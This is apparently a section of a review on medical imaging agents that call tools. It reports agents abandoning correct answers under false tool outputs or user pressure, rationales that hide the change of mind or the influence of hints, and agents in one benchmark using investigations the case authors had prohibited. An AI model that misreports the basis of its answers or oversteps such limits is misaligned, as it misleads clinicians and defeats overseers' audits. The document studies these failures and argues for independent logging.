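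The sentence may have worked partly because it came in the user's message, and models often give in to users. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had a scripted user object to correct answers on 400 VQA-RAD questions. Four small open models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers, usually at the first objection. A user who insisted without claiming any authority or showing any document changed 46% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers and 60% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. When the user cited a specialist, the figures were 91% and 78%. These models seem to give in more often when the user claims authority, but they still abandon many answers when the user doesn't.

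However, agents do not always believe users more than tools. When Yang and colleagues moved the same kind of false content from a tool output to the user's message, agents adopted it about as often for web search (75.4% from the tool, 77.4% from the user) and for sub-agents (39.0% and 36.7%). For arithmetic, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The arithmetic prompt told the agent to use the tool, which may explain part of that difference.

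A diagnostic agent in a hospital would read colleagues' notes as well as tool outputs. A safety test that falsifies only the tool outputs could therefore make the agent look more robust than it is.

### Reasons that hide the change of mind

In the medical test, the agents' final rationales gave almost no sign that an agent had abandoned its earlier answer. Roy and colleagues used a language model to check the rationales for any mention of a disagreement with the false finding. Commission errors occurred in eleven combinations of model and condition. In ten of them, no rationale for a commission error mentioned the disagreement, and in the eleventh, 2 of 13 did.

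When agents switched from a correct answer to a wrong one (a commission error), they usually cited the image as the basis for the new answer. Depending on the model and condition, 67% to 100% of their rationales did so. After false tool outputs, Haiku 4.5 didn't mention the tool in 40% of its rationales for these errors.

In one case, Opus 5 first wrote that both halves of the diaphragm had their normal dome shape, with no flattening to suggest overinflated lungs. After seeing the radiologist's sentence about the same image, it agreed with the radiologist and described overexpanded lungs with "loss of the normal diaphragmatic dome contour". A doctor who saw only the second rationale would take it for an independent reading that supported the radiologist's.

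The agents had only one sentence to explain their answers, and nobody had asked them to report conflicts. The judge was Sonnet 5, one of the four models under test, and no human checked its labels. Even so, storing the agent's answer before the tool call and comparing it with the final one seems a sound way for software to detect such a reversal, which the final rationale may not mention.

Conversely, a model can state the correct evidence and still give the wrong answer. In some of Ahmed and colleagues' conversations, the user attached a fake prescription that contradicted the scan. In 915 conversations, a model explicitly rejected the prescription and kept its correct answer, but in 40% of these it later changed its answer. When asked whether both kidneys were visible, Qwen3-VL-8B answered no, but added that the prescription was fictional and that the scan clearly showed both kidneys.

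Yang and colleagues examined the longer reasoning that some models produce before they answer. When two Qwen models adopted a false arithmetic result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict or problem in 88% and 96% of runs and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. But across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false search or arithmetic result warned the user, or 1.5% excluding one model that warned unusually often.

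A log that includes this reasoning could therefore reveal doubts that the answer leaves out. This would work less well with GPT and Gemini, because the researchers could get only summaries of their reasoning. GPT's summaries included a conflict in only 4% to 15% of the runs that had one.

### Telling the agent to verify

Roy and colleagues repeated the tool condition with an instruction to check automated findings against the image. Commission errors fell from 83.3% to 50.0% for Haiku 4.5, from 42.9% to 21.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 20.0% to zero for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 stayed at 7.7%. Although all three rates fell, none of the reductions is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The rationales for the remaining errors all cited the image, and still none mentioned a conflict.

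With more data, the effect of such instructions looks real but modest. Yang and colleagues tried three on six models. "Compare" told the agent to compare the tool's output with what it already knew. "Verify" told it to respond to a conflict with one substantially different check, such as a new search or another way of doing the calculation. "Disclose" told it to report conflicting evidence to the user. The table gives the adoption rate for false outputs, followed in brackets by accuracy when the outputs were correct:

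| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Disclose | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

The researchers prefer "verify" because "compare" also made agents less likely to accept correct outputs. For web search, nearly all of the lost accuracy came from one of the six models, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The benefit of "verify" was also uneven. It cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false arithmetic results from 60.4% to 31.3% but did not help the same model with web search.

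This experiment probably understates how much verification can help, because agents that checked a false result got the same mistake again. The researchers' software also altered the results of follow-up searches, the sub-agent returned the same false summary every time, and the code tool distorted every number it printed. Two segmentation models trained on the same labels would pose much the same problem. Checking against an independent source might help considerably more.

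Reliability labels had a similarly small effect. When instructed to consider the labels, agents adopted false search results 70.3% of the time when the results were labeled "low" reliability and 74.9% of the time when they were labeled "high". Without the instruction, no label made a statistically significant difference. A hospital that attaches a tool's known error rate to its outputs should therefore not expect the agent to use that information well unprompted.

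Training did not solve the problem either, at least with the few hundred examples or questions the researchers used. The most consistent method trained models on pairs of responses to the same false output, one that resisted it and one that adopted it. This reduced adoption in all three models tested, but by at most 4.7 points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on successful runs with correct search results raised its adoption of false ones by 12 points. When examples of successful resistance were added to the training set, adoption was still about 10 points higher than before training.

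Yang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three of the models. Using the activity recorded after an arithmetic result came back, a simple statistical classifier could distinguish correct results from false ones almost without error, even in runs where the model went on to accept the false result. The researchers then tried to use this signal by shifting the internal activity in the direction associated with false results. A small shift reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption of false results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on the altered problems from 23% to 29%. The same shift barely changed adoption in Gemma-4-31B, and its accuracy fell from 17% to 7%. A large shift left Qwen3-30B with only 10% accuracy even when the tool was right.

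The signal might be more useful for flagging cases for human review. But the classifier was trained on one kind of artificial arithmetic error, and many of those errors were very large or had the wrong sign. Nobody has tested whether it would detect a plausible but false finding on an X-ray.

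## When chest X-ray tools disagree: learning which one to trust

In the experiments with false findings, the agent had to choose between a tool's output and its own first answer. An agent with several tools also has to decide what to do when two of them disagree, and its own reading of the X-ray may be worse than either tool's.

Huai and colleagues studied this with two models that answer questions about medical images, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B, and a reasoner, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that could call them as tools. On 618 multiple-choice questions from CheXbench, the reasoner scored 52.4% by itself, MedGemma 66.7% and Lingshu 70.2%. When the untrained reasoner called both tools and combined their answers, it scored 69.3%, slightly less than Lingshu alone.

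In one example from Huai and colleagues, MedGemma gives a short, correct answer without explanation, and Lingshu gives a wrong answer with a detailed justification. The untrained agent follows Lingshu. They think the detail probably led it to do so, but they didn't test this by varying the length of the answers. In the study by Lim and colleagues, Lingshu's clear language was no guide to its accuracy, so a detailed justification would be a poor reason to believe it.

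Based on the published percentages, the two tools disagreed on 174 questions where one of them was right. Lingshu was right on 98 of these and MedGemma on 76, so an agent that always followed Lingshu would have chosen correctly 56.3% of the time. The untrained agent did about as well, at 54.0%, as did a MedRAX-style agent with the same reasoner and tools, at 57.5%.

### Learning by trying each tool

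In February 2026, Huai and colleagues introduced TEA-CXA, an agent that learns from experience which tool to trust. The training works as follows:

1. The agent sends the film and the question to both tools.

2. If the tools disagree, the agent picks one to trust. Its prompt tells it to choose at random, so that it doesn't always favour the tool with the longer answer. It makes several attempts at each question, and different attempts can follow different tools.

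3. Software scores each attempt. A correct final answer earns 1 point, and correct formatting of the answer and of the tool calls earns 0.1 each:

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + R_{\text{answer format}} + R_{\text{call format}}$$

4. The training algorithm makes attempts with above-average scores more likely in future and attempts with below-average scores less likely.

Suppose the agent makes four attempts, all correctly formatted. Two follow MedGemma and are right, so they score 1.2, and two follow Lingshu and are wrong, so they score 0.2. The algorithm subtracts the mean (0.7) and divides by the standard deviation (0.5), which gives +1 for the first pair and −1 for the second. Over many questions, the agent can learn that one tool does better on a certain type of question without being given the tools' error rates.

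After training, the agent scored 73.8%, compared with 69.6% for the MedRAX-style agent, a difference of 26 questions. Huai and colleagues trained their agent on part of the benchmark and tested it on the rest, in three rotations, so it had practised on similar questions and the MedRAX-style agent hadn't. But practice alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, because a reasoner trained on the questions without tools scored 62.8%, and combining its answers with the tools' answers gave 69.7%.

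### Why 63 conflicts still went wrong

The trained agent chose the right tool in 63.8% of the 174 conflicts. These counts, worked out from the published percentages, show where it improved:

| Question set | Conflicts with one right tool | Lingshu right | MedRAX-style agent right | Trained agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad-Restruct | 26 | 16 | 11 | 18 |
| SLAKE | 29 | 23 | 22 | 26 |
| OpenI | 119 | 59 | 66 | 67 |
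| All | 174 | 98 | 100 | 111 |

(The MedRAX-style agent's percentages are inconsistent by one question.)

In the other 63 conflicts, the agent received the correct answer from one of its tools and rejected it. This happened on about a tenth of all questions and accounted for 39% of the agent's errors. More accurate tools might have prevented some of these errors, but better use of the existing tools would have too.

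Most of the wrong choices (52 of 63) were on OpenI, where the agent did little better than chance. The two tools were almost equally reliable in those conflicts, with Lingshu right 59 times and MedGemma 60 times, so knowing which tool is better on average doesn't help. The agent would have to recognise the particular films or questions that each tool gets wrong, and apparently it mostly didn't.

Better choices between conflicting tools account for only about 11 of the 26 additional correct answers. The other 15 came from questions on which the tools agreed or were both wrong. The training must have improved something besides the choice of tool, so the overall score overstates how much the agent learned about which tool to trust.

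### The best tool and the best choice for each film

An ideal selector that always followed the right tool when there was one would have answered about 510 of the 618 questions correctly, or 82.5%. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, define the distance between the best single tool and such a selector. Let $x$ be the film, $q$ the finding in question, $y$ the correct answer, $p_k$ the output of tool $k$, and $\mathbf{p}$ the outputs of all the tools. With a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong an answer is,

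$$R_{\text{single}} = \min_k \mathbb{E}[\ell(p_k, y)], \qquad R_{\text{oracle}} = \inf_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[\ell(\pi(x, q, \mathbf{p}), y)]$$

$$\Delta = R_{\text{single}} - R_{\text{oracle}}$$

Here $\pi$ is any rule that turns the film, the question and the tool outputs into an answer. If the loss is the error rate, then for MedGemma and Lingshu it is 29.8% with the best single tool and 17.5% with the ideal selector, a gap of 12.3 percentage points.

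That selector is given the correct answer, though, and a real agent isn't. The rule $\pi$ in the definition uses only the film, the question and the tools' outputs, so it could probably close only part of the gap. In Gan and colleagues' charts, the accuracy of such a selector rises as they add tools, but it would rise even if the tools were useless. If six tools answer yes or no at random, at least one is right 98% of the time ($1 - 0.5^6$). A large gap therefore doesn't prove that an agent could learn to choose well.

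### A bonus for rightly overruling the majority

To close part of the gap, Gan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with six chest X-ray tools. They call the method CSRL, short for collaborative synergy reinforcement learning. It uses the same kind of trial and error as TEA-CXA, but the agent gives a probability $\hat{p}$ that the finding is present. The reward has three parts:

$$R = \underbrace{1 - (\hat{p} - y)^2}_{\text{Brier reward}} + R_{\text{override}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

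The Brier reward increases as the probability gets closer to $y$, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it isn't. The agent gets no Brier reward unless at least one tool has returned a valid result. The override term is +0.1 if the agent is right and the majority of the tools it called is wrong, −0.1 if the agent is wrong and the majority is right, and zero otherwise. Correct formatting earns 0.1.

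Suppose three tools give probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 for fluid around the lung. The majority says there is none. The agent can side with the majority and answer 0.3, or overrule it and answer 0.7:

| | Agent answers 0.7 | Agent answers 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid present | 0.91 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.11 | 0.51 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.61 |
| No fluid | 0.51 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.51 | 0.91 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.01 |

Overruling the majority gains 0.50 if there is fluid and loses 0.50 if there isn't, so it raises the agent's expected reward only when fluid is more likely than not. The override term increases both the gain and the loss from 0.40 to 0.50. It therefore gives more weight to films on which the agent and the majority disagree, but doesn't reward the agent simply for disagreeing.

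CSRL also trains more often on films where the tools disagree, because the agent learns little about which to trust when all six are right. Average accuracy on three datasets fell by 2.2 percentage points without this sampling and by 0.9 points without the override bonus, so the choice of training films seems to matter more than the bonus.

### Results on unfamiliar datasets

Gan and colleagues trained the agent on two large collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and also tested it on four others. These are the accuracies on the four unfamiliar datasets:

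| Dataset | Best single tool on average (CheXzero) | Majority vote | Best tool for each disease | CSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.603 | 0.608 | 0.617 | 0.664 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.904 | 0.934 | 0.822 | 0.935 |
| NIH-Google | 0.781 | 0.830 | 0.866 | 0.889 |
| RSNA | 0.683 | 0.745 | 0.492 | 0.772 |

(In the majority vote, a tie counts as negative.)

A fixed ranking of tools can fail badly on new films, as the column for the best tool per disease shows. This method scored 0.801 on CheXpert but only 0.492 on RSNA, a pneumonia dataset. Its RSNA score is identical to the CheXagent tool's, so it evidently relied on CheXagent there. CheXagent had been the most accurate tool on both training collections.

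The trained agent can also end up relying on a single tool. When Gan and colleagues allowed it only one tool per film, it scored 0.786 on CheXpert and 0.507 on ChestX-ray14, again the same as CheXagent. It had apparently learned to call CheXagent for every film. When allowed up to three tools, it scored 0.690 on ChestX-ray14. Calling several tools seems to protect the agent when one of them does badly on new data.

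Accuracy alone can mislead, because most films don't show any given disease and a model that usually answers no will often be right. Without tools or training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an accuracy of 0.722 on ChestX-ray14, higher than CSRL's. But its F1 score, which combines the share of diseased films it finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, was only 0.155, against CSRL's 0.301. Of all the methods tested, CSRL had the highest average F1 score across the six datasets, at 0.578. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without these tools, came second at 0.530.

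### Checking the claim instead of ranking the tools

An agent can also settle a conflict without learning anything about the tools in advance. In *CXRAgent*, a validator checks the film for evidence for and against each statement a tool makes. It then rewrites the statement in a standard form and adds a verdict on how well the image supports it. In one case, MedGemma reports an overinflated right upper lung, while another tool, LLaVA-Rad, describes clear lungs. The validator looks for the usual signs of overinflation, such as unusually dark lungs or a flattened diaphragm, finds none, and marks MedGemma's claim as "not well-supported".

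The developers tested this on 11 types of task from CheXbench, so the scores aren't comparable with those on the 618 questions. The full system also includes a team of AI specialists that discuss the case:

| Central model | No tools | Tools | Tools and validator | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.9% | 60.5% | 64.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 60.3% | 63.0% | 65.4% | 67.0% |

For GPT-4o, the tools alone added almost nothing, and the validator added 3.8 points. Part of that gain might come from the standard format rather than the checking, since the developers didn't test the two separately. When GPT-4o identified the direction from which a film was taken, its accuracy fell from 79.0% without tools to 72.7% with them, and the validator raised it only to 73.3%. Like the glaucoma checker, the validator can reject a false claim only if it interprets the image well enough to detect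 the problem.

*RadAgents* looks for outside evidence instead. As in the trachea example, a disagreement triggers a search of the MIMIC-CXR training collection for similar films and their reports. Software converts each film into a list of 768 numbers and finds the films with the most similar lists. The agent can also use a grounding tool to check a finding.

Retrieval raised accuracy from 71.5% to 74.6% on the same 618 questions that Huai and colleagues used, and from 66.9% to 73.6% on ChestAgentBench. The 74.6% is slightly higher than TEA-CXA's 73.8%, but the two systems use different reasoners and tools, so we can't tell which way of settling conflicts between tools is better.

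It is also unclear how much of the gain came from settling conflicts. In the smaller test of conflict resolution described earlier, tools or sub-agents disagreed on only 9 of 50 questions. If they disagreed as often on ChestAgentBench, retrieval would have had to correct a net 37% of the conflicts to raise the total score by 6.7 points. That is possible, but the retrieved reports may also have helped the agent in other ways.

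Retrieving five films instead of one raised the share of retrievals that improved the answer from 48% to 65%, but it also raised the share that made the answer worse from 9% to 20%. The whole system took 41 seconds per question on ChestAgentBench, compared with 25 for a single agent, and used about three times as much computing.

### When learned trust goes out of date

Which tool an agent should trust can depend on how common the condition is among its patients. Suppose one tool has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70 for fluid around the lung, and another has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95. If their errors are independent, the first reports fluid and the second doesn't in 28.5% of patients with fluid (0.95 × 0.30) and 28.5% of patients without it (0.30 × 0.95). This disagreement therefore isn't evidence for or against fluid, and the probability of fluid is the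 same as its prevalence.

The agent should trust the first tool in an emergency department where 60% of patients have fluid, but the second in a clinic where 5% do. An agent that learned to trust the first tool in the emergency department and kept doing so in the clinic would be wrong in 95% of these conflicts.

A new X-ray machine could also change which tool is right. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) classifies differences between X-ray machines as a possible shortcut, a pattern that a model may use instead of the signs of disease. A tool that relies on one machine's image noise might do worse on another machine, while the other tool's accuracy stays the same.

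Updating a tool poses a similar problem. On SLAKE, Lingshu was right in 23 of the 29 conflicts. If a new version of MedGemma reversed those numbers, an agent that still always followed Lingshu would be right in only 6. Neither Huai and colleagues nor Gan and colleagues tested their agents with an updated tool. Retraining on local films might help, but when Gan and colleagues added ChestX-ray14 films to the training data, accuracy on that dataset fell from 0.664 to 0.638.

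An agent's trust in its tools is easier to correct when it is stored outside the model that does the reasoning. *PathoSage* (2026) describes an agent for pathology images that keeps a reliability score for each tool and type of image, and updates it as results come in. A hospital could inspect this score and reset it when a tool changes, which it can't easily do with preferences learned during training. The memory of past tool calls in *EATS* has the same advantage, and some of the accuracy it adds seems to carry over between datasets. With Qwen3-VL 32B, a memory built entirely from other datasets raised accuracy on ChestAgentBench by 0.7 points, a little over half the gain from a memory built on the benchmark itself. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

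### When all the tools make the same mistake

If every tool gives the same wrong answer, there is no conflict to settle. Each OpenI question has only two options, so two tools that are both wrong must agree. Based on the published scores, MedGemma and Lingshu were both wrong on 75 of the 380 questions, compared with about 48 if their errors had been independent. When the two tools agreed, they were wrong 29% of the time.

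The trained agent got at least five of those 75 questions right, presumably from its own reading of the film. But training does little to help with such cases. If every attempt follows the tools to the same wrong answer, they all earn the same reward, so the algorithm has no better attempt to reinforce. CSRL also trains less often on films that all the tools get wrong, since these may be mislabeled or too hard for the tools.

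The validator in *CXRAgent* might catch some of these errors, because it checks every claim, even when the tools agree. Another option is to reject a measurement when the film is unsuitable for it, whatever the other tools report. In *X-Ragent* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), software checks whether the film was taken from a suitable angle and whether the outlines are good enough before the agent receives measurements such as heart size. In one case without this check, a tool reported that the right lung appeared only about 36% as large as the left. The measurement wasn't valid for that film, and the agent changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

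On ChestAgentBench, the check withheld measurements for 31% of the questions. It made 17 wrong answers right and 11 right answers wrong, a net gain of six questions out of 2,500, which could easily be chance. The check works without a second tool, but its developers have to know in advance which films each measurement can't handle.

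## RadAgent: CT reports with a log of every step

A report on a chest CT contains dozens of statements about the lungs, heart, bones and other organs. If a model writes them all at once, a doctor can't see the basis for any of them. The April preprint *RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds the report in steps and records each one.

### From a first draft to a finished report

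CT-Chat, an open model that takes a whole CT scan and answers in text, writes the first draft. The reasoner is Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. It works only with text, so unlike GPT-4o in MedRAX it can't look at the scan and depends entirely on its ten tools:

| Job | Number of tools | Model behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Write a draft report | 1 | CT-Chat |
| Answer a question about the whole scan | 1 | CT-Chat |
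| Answer a question about chosen slices | 1 | Gemma 3 27B |
| Give probabilities for 18 findings | 1 | CT-CLIP |
| Outline organs, or fluid around the lungs and heart | 2 | TotalSegmentator |
| Pick slices or adjust the contrast | 4 | none |

The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It calls CT-Chat for a draft.

2. It goes through a checklist of nine items, such as the airways, the lung tissue, the heart, the bones and any medical devices. For each item it decides which tool to call and what to ask.

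3. At each step, it updates a list of preliminary findings.

4. When it decides that it has enough information, it summarises the last version of the list as the final report.

The agent's prompt includes a warning that tools make mistakes and an instruction to settle contradictions between them by majority agreement. The list must not contain contradictions, and the report doesn't have to name the tools behind its findings. A doctor who reads only the report therefore can't tell whether any tools disagreed.

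### What the training rewards

Roschewitz and colleagues trained the reasoner by trial and error, much as TEA-CXA learned which X-ray tool to trust. They used 150 rounds of six scans, with eight attempts at each scan. In the last 60 rounds, each attempt earned

$$R = R_{\text{quality}} + 0.2R_{\text{diversity}} + 0.2R_{\text{coherence}} + 0.1R_{\text{success}} + 0.2R_{\text{judge}}$$

The quality term, worth up to 2 points, compares the findings in the agent's report with those in the radiologist's. Diversity is the share of the ten tools that the agent used. Coherence is the share of tool calls whose output was useful for the report or for a later call. Success is the share of calls that ran properly. For the last term, another language model rates whether the agent followed the checklist and called its tools in a sensible order.

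The researchers left this rating out of the first 90 rounds of training because strict judging from the start made the reports worse. When they left it out of the whole training, the agent stopped following the checklist.

A call that fails silently still gets full points for success, because it ran without an error. The agent loses points for it mainly if it makes the final report worse. None of the terms measures whether the agent's written reasoning gives the actual reasons for a finding.

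### Better reports that still miss a lot

The researchers compared RadAgent with CT-Chat alone on the test scans of CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CTs with reports. Software checked each report for 18 common findings and computed F1 scores. RadAgent's macro-F1, which gives every type of finding equal weight, was 5.8 points higher, and its micro-F1, which pools all findings, was 5.1 points higher.

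Roschewitz and colleagues also give these as relative gains of 35.4% and 18.6%, so the scores must have risen from about 16 to 22 and from about 27 to 32 or 33, out of 100. A system would have an F1 of 33 if it found a third of the abnormalities and a third of those it reported were correct. RadAgent therefore improves on a weak baseline, but its reports are still far from reliable.

Most of the gain came from findings that CT-Chat often misses. Some of it required no training, because an untrained agent with the same tools and checklist already had a higher macro-F1 than CT-Chat. On scans from another hospital system, however, the untrained agent had a lower micro-F1 than CT-Chat, while the trained agent still beat CT-Chat.

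### One report, step by step

An abridged trace in the paper shows how a statement in the draft can survive a contradiction:

1. CT-Chat's draft describes slight emphysema (damaged air sacs) and nodules a few millimetres across, both in both lungs.

2. The agent calls the classifier, which returns "negative" for lung nodules with a probability of 0.4341. Emphysema is also among its 18 findings, and the trace puts it in the group with low probabilities.

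3. The agent doesn't comment on either conflict. It asks CT-Chat a series of questions based on the checklist. The answers are negative for major abnormalities but confirm that the patient has medical devices.

4. The agent writes that it has checked every item. Its report includes the emphysema and the nodules, and adds: "Devices like catheters, tubes, lines, pacemakers, or surgical clips were present."

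The nodules may be real, since a probability of 0.43 is only weak evidence against them and very small nodules are easy to miss. The paper doesn't give the radiologist's report for this scan, so readers can't tell whether the draft or the classifier was right. But a doctor who reads the final report sees both findings stated with no sign of doubt, and might order a follow-up scan for the nodules.

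The sentence about devices is worse because it repeats the checklist almost word for word. The tool probably answered yes to a question that listed all these devices, and the agent rewrote the question as a finding. A doctor can't tell from the sentence whether the patient has a pacemaker, a surgical clip, or any device at all.

### Which call could expose a false finding

An invented finding in the draft stays in the report unless a later call leads the agent to remove it. In the most common sequences after training, the agent gets a draft from CT-Chat, runs the classifier, and then calls CT-Chat repeatedly, so the same model writes the draft and answers most of the checks. If the agent counts both the draft and CT-Chat's answer to a check, the majority rule gives CT-Chat two votes and the classifier one.

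Jin and colleagues' results suggest that asking the same model a second question is a weak check. The classifier is a different model, but it comes from the same research project as CT-Chat, so the two may fail on some of the same cases.

Other tools in the set could check some findings better. If the draft wrongly reports fluid around the lungs, the agent can call the tool that outlines such fluid, and an empty outline would contradict the draft. The doctor could also look at the outline.

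Small nodules are harder, because none of the tools outlines them. The agent could extract five evenly spaced slices and ask Gemma about those. But in a scan of 300 slices, each 1 mm thick, a 5 mm nodule would appear on one of the five only about 8% of the time (5 × 5 / 300), so a negative answer would be very weak evidence that the nodule is absent.

If the draft misses a finding, the agent has no statement about it to check. The classifier can still reveal the omission, because it scores all 18 findings regardless of what the draft contains. For any other finding, such as a broken rib, the agent depends on the checklist to prompt the right question, and it will probably put that question to the same model that missed the fracture.

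### False hints on 1,000 scans

The researchers also tested whether a hint in the request could change the report. They took 1,000 random CT-RATE scans and picked one finding for each. They ran each scan without a hint, with a correct hint and with a false one, such as "Hint: I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification" for a patient without it.

Let $y$ be the correct answer for the finding, $\hat{y}_0$ the system's answer without a hint, and $\hat{y}_{\text{false}}$ its answer after the false hint. Then

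$$\text{robustness} = P(\hat{y}_{\text{false}} = y \mid \hat{y}_0 = y)$$

After a false hint, 83.7% of RadAgent's originally correct answers stayed correct, compared with 58.9% of CT-Chat's. In the terms used earlier, the commission-error rates were 16.3% and 41.1%, with a user supplying the false finding.

The second measure covers correct and false hints. Let $h$ be the answer that a hint suggests and $\hat{y}_h$ the system's answer after it:

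$$\text{faithfulness} = P(\text{output acknowledges the hint} \mid \hat{y}_h \neq \hat{y}_0,\ \hat{y}_h = h)$$

Faithfulness measures how often the report or trace mentions the hint as a source in cases where the answer changed to match it. It was 37.0% for RadAgent and 0.0% for CT-Chat. The comparison somewhat favors RadAgent, because CT-Chat writes only a report, and radiology reports don't normally discuss the wording of the request.

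The 37.0% is based on fairly few cases. A language model produced the labels, and the researchers checked them by having a second model relabel up to 100 cases of each kind. They found only 61 cases in which RadAgent acknowledged the hint, which implies that it changed its answer to match the hint in about 165 of the 2,000 runs with a hint, or about 8%. With so few cases, the true faithfulness could be anywhere from about 30% to 44%.

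The two models agreed on 91% of the relabelled cases. Roschewitz and colleagues treat 37.0% as an upper bound because the labels are imperfect, but labelling mistakes could also make the figure too low. Chance may also lower it, because the reasoner runs at a setting that makes its answers vary. Some answers would have changed without any hint, and in those cases there would be no influence to acknowledge in the trace. A repeat run without a hint would have shown how often this happens.

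The figure means that when a hint had apparently changed a finding, the trace failed to mention the hint about five times in eight. So if a doctor writes "suspected calcification" on a request and the report then lists calcification, a trace full of tool calls doesn't show that the finding came from the scan alone.

Under the labelling rules, a sentence such as "You mentioned bronchiectasis, and that matches the scan" counts as acknowledging the hint, but it can still mislead because it presents the scan as independent confirmation. A second run without the hint would be a better test of the hint's influence.

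### What a useful log holds

A log is most useful if it stores what happened separately from the model's explanation of it. Software can record the events whether or not the model mentions them. These are the main entries, with what each would reveal in the trace above or in a second trace from the paper, in which the agent also had to check for devices:

| What to store | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
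| Model and version for every call | CT-Chat wrote the draft and also answered the checks |
| Identifier of the scan and of any slices used | In the second run, the answer about devices rests on five slices out of about 300 |
| Arguments, including the full question | The sentence about devices copies the checklist |
| Raw output | The classifier contradicted the draft |
| Confidence | "Negative" for nodules meant a probability of 0.4341 |
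| Errors and retries | In the second run, one tool failed before another gave an answer |
| Which output each finding relied on | The nodules came from the draft |

In that second run, the whole-scan tool returned "Please provide the CT volume." The agent extracted five slices and sent them to Gemma instead, which described several catheters with their tips in the superior vena cava, a large vein above the heart. This answer is doubtful, although the paper presents it as a successful recovery. Gemma placed the tips on slices 49, 99 and 149, which span about a third of the scan, probably at least 10 cm, and the vein is only about 7 cm long. A reader can notice this only because the trace includes the slice numbers.

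Recording the model version is hard when an outside company runs the model. The agent-auditing system described in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) stores both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider returned. *LeakBench* (2026) does the same for agents that build clinical prediction models, but warns that the returned name doesn't prove the version is unchanged.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* also stores the complete text that the reasoner received before each call. A tool's raw output doesn't always match what the reasoner received, because software may shorten it or leave it out.

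The agent shouldn't write the log. In *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant for scientists, separate software adds one line for every action and never changes earlier lines. Each line includes a fingerprint of each file involved, a short code that changes if the file's contents change. The log is still incomplete because it keeps only a shortened preview of arguments longer than 4 kilobytes.

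For hospitals, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a common format named MedLog. It opens a record when a model call starts, so a call that fails still leaves one. A shared run number links the steps of an agent, and an identifier can stand in for an image that is too large to store. But the reasoning and confidence scores from intermediate steps go in an optional field, which a hospital may fill in for only a sample of runs. The 0.4341 could be lost that way. (A later section covers the legal duties to keep logs.)

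The last entry in the table is the most difficult. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that a log should include the rule behind a decision, the action that followed, and which step used which output. For the nodules, the log entry might state that the draft was positive, the classifier was negative, and the agent kept the finding. RadAgent's successive lists of findings help because software can use them to find the step where a finding first appears.

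But the order of events doesn't prove what caused the finding. To test that, someone could remove or change one tool output and rerun the remaining steps several times, since the answers vary. If the nodules disappear from the report whenever the draft omits them, and stay no matter what the classifier returns, the finding depends on the draft.

The model's written reasoning can't replace such a test. It often failed to disclose the influence of hints, and agents that changed their answers after Roy and colleagues gave them false findings usually didn't disclose the change. The reasoning is still worth storing because it sometimes includes a doubt that the report omits, but a reviewer should check it against the recorded events.

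### What many logs reveal together

Nobody can read every trace in a busy hospital. In one New York pilot, MedLog produced 2.9 million records in 244 days. But software can search them for patterns, and some faults show up only across many patients.

One example is BEACON, a single prediction model (not an agent) that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern. Doctors had noticed many alarms just after patients arrived. Noori and colleagues found in the logs of 212 admissions that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, when doctors are already paying close attention, and the unit stopped sending them those alarms. In the logs, the researchers also found a fault that nobody at the bedside could see. The longer a patient had gone without a laboratory test, the lower the risk the model predicted, even for patients who deteriorated within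 the next eight hours.

Logs also let evaluators check how an agent reached a correct answer. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) tested 16 agents on 750 real patient cases that required searching medical records. Up to one in five correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case authors had prohibited. The best accuracy was 76.1%, according to Scale Labs, which published the benchmark. When a verdict counted only if the process behind it was sound, accuracy fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking of the agents changed.

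### The CURE-Bench audit

Demirhan, Ma and colleagues used logs to examine an agent they had entered in the CURE-Bench competition (*Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge*, May 2026). CURE-Bench tests reasoning about drugs and treatments, with tools that look up sources such as drug labels. It doesn't involve diagnosis from images, so the error rates found there don't apply to RadAgent, but any agent that calls tools can fail in similar ways.

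The agent answered 69.6% of the hidden test questions correctly. The logs for 2,079 questions contained 342,515 tool calls that failed because a required parameter was missing, such as the drug's name in a request for a drug label. That is an average of 165 per question, and these calls made up more than 99% of all failures. The count doesn't give the share of calls that failed, since that depends on how many succeeded. Still, no one could have detected a fault on this scale from the accuracy score alone.

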